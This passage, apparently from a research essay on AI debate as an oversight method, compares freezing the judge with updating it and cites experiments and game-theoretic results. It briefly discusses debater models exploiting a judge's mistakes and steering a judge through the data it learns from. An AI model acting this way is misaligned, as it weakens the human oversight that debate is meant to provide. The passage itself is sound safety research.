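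The biggest difference between debate training and the setting of the theorems is its purpose. The theorems treat the probability of each type as fixed, whereas developers train debaters to change it, by making correct solutions more common. As with factories that might dump waste, a rule can then be valuable because of the conduct it encourages, even if it isn't the most accurate rule for the cases that remain. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect commitment to have zero value in debate training. They might still apply to a debate between finished models, where the solution is already written and the debaters choose only how to present it.

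Even then, a critic and a solver who argue about the same solution have related information, so the theorem for several advocates, which assumes their information is independent, doesn't cover them. Word limits also violate the normality assumption, though the result for one advocate and two verdicts doesn't need it.

### The case for fixing the judge and the case for updating it

The experiments that directly compare updating a judge with freezing it favour updating. A judge that keeps learning can correct mistakes that advocates have begun to exploit, which a frozen judge can't do. But the frozen judges in these experiments were not trained to withstand the advocates' response, so the results don't show that updating beats a well-chosen fixed rule. The rule-based program in *Cooper* suggests that such a rule can do almost as well as updating.

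Updating a judge also requires some way to tell which answers are correct. Hong and colleagues had the correct answers, and Wolf and colleagues had a larger model to consult. Li and colleagues used no labels, but had to rely on questions where the model already agreed with itself, and a model can be consistently wrong. Reliable labels are scarce for the tasks where people most want debate. A fixed judge needs no new labels, and the debaters cannot steer it by supplying its training data. Developers can also test it once and know that it won't change later, although the producer example shows that they would have to test it against debaters trained to beat it.

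Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than repeatedly updating a reward model, because the debaters' abilities help the judge and grow along with the problem. The judge's rule stays fixed while the critic adapts. In their preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, which suggests that the critic's adaptation matters. They also cite contrary evidence from Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by picking the best of many sampled arguments and found that optimising the critic along with the solver added little.
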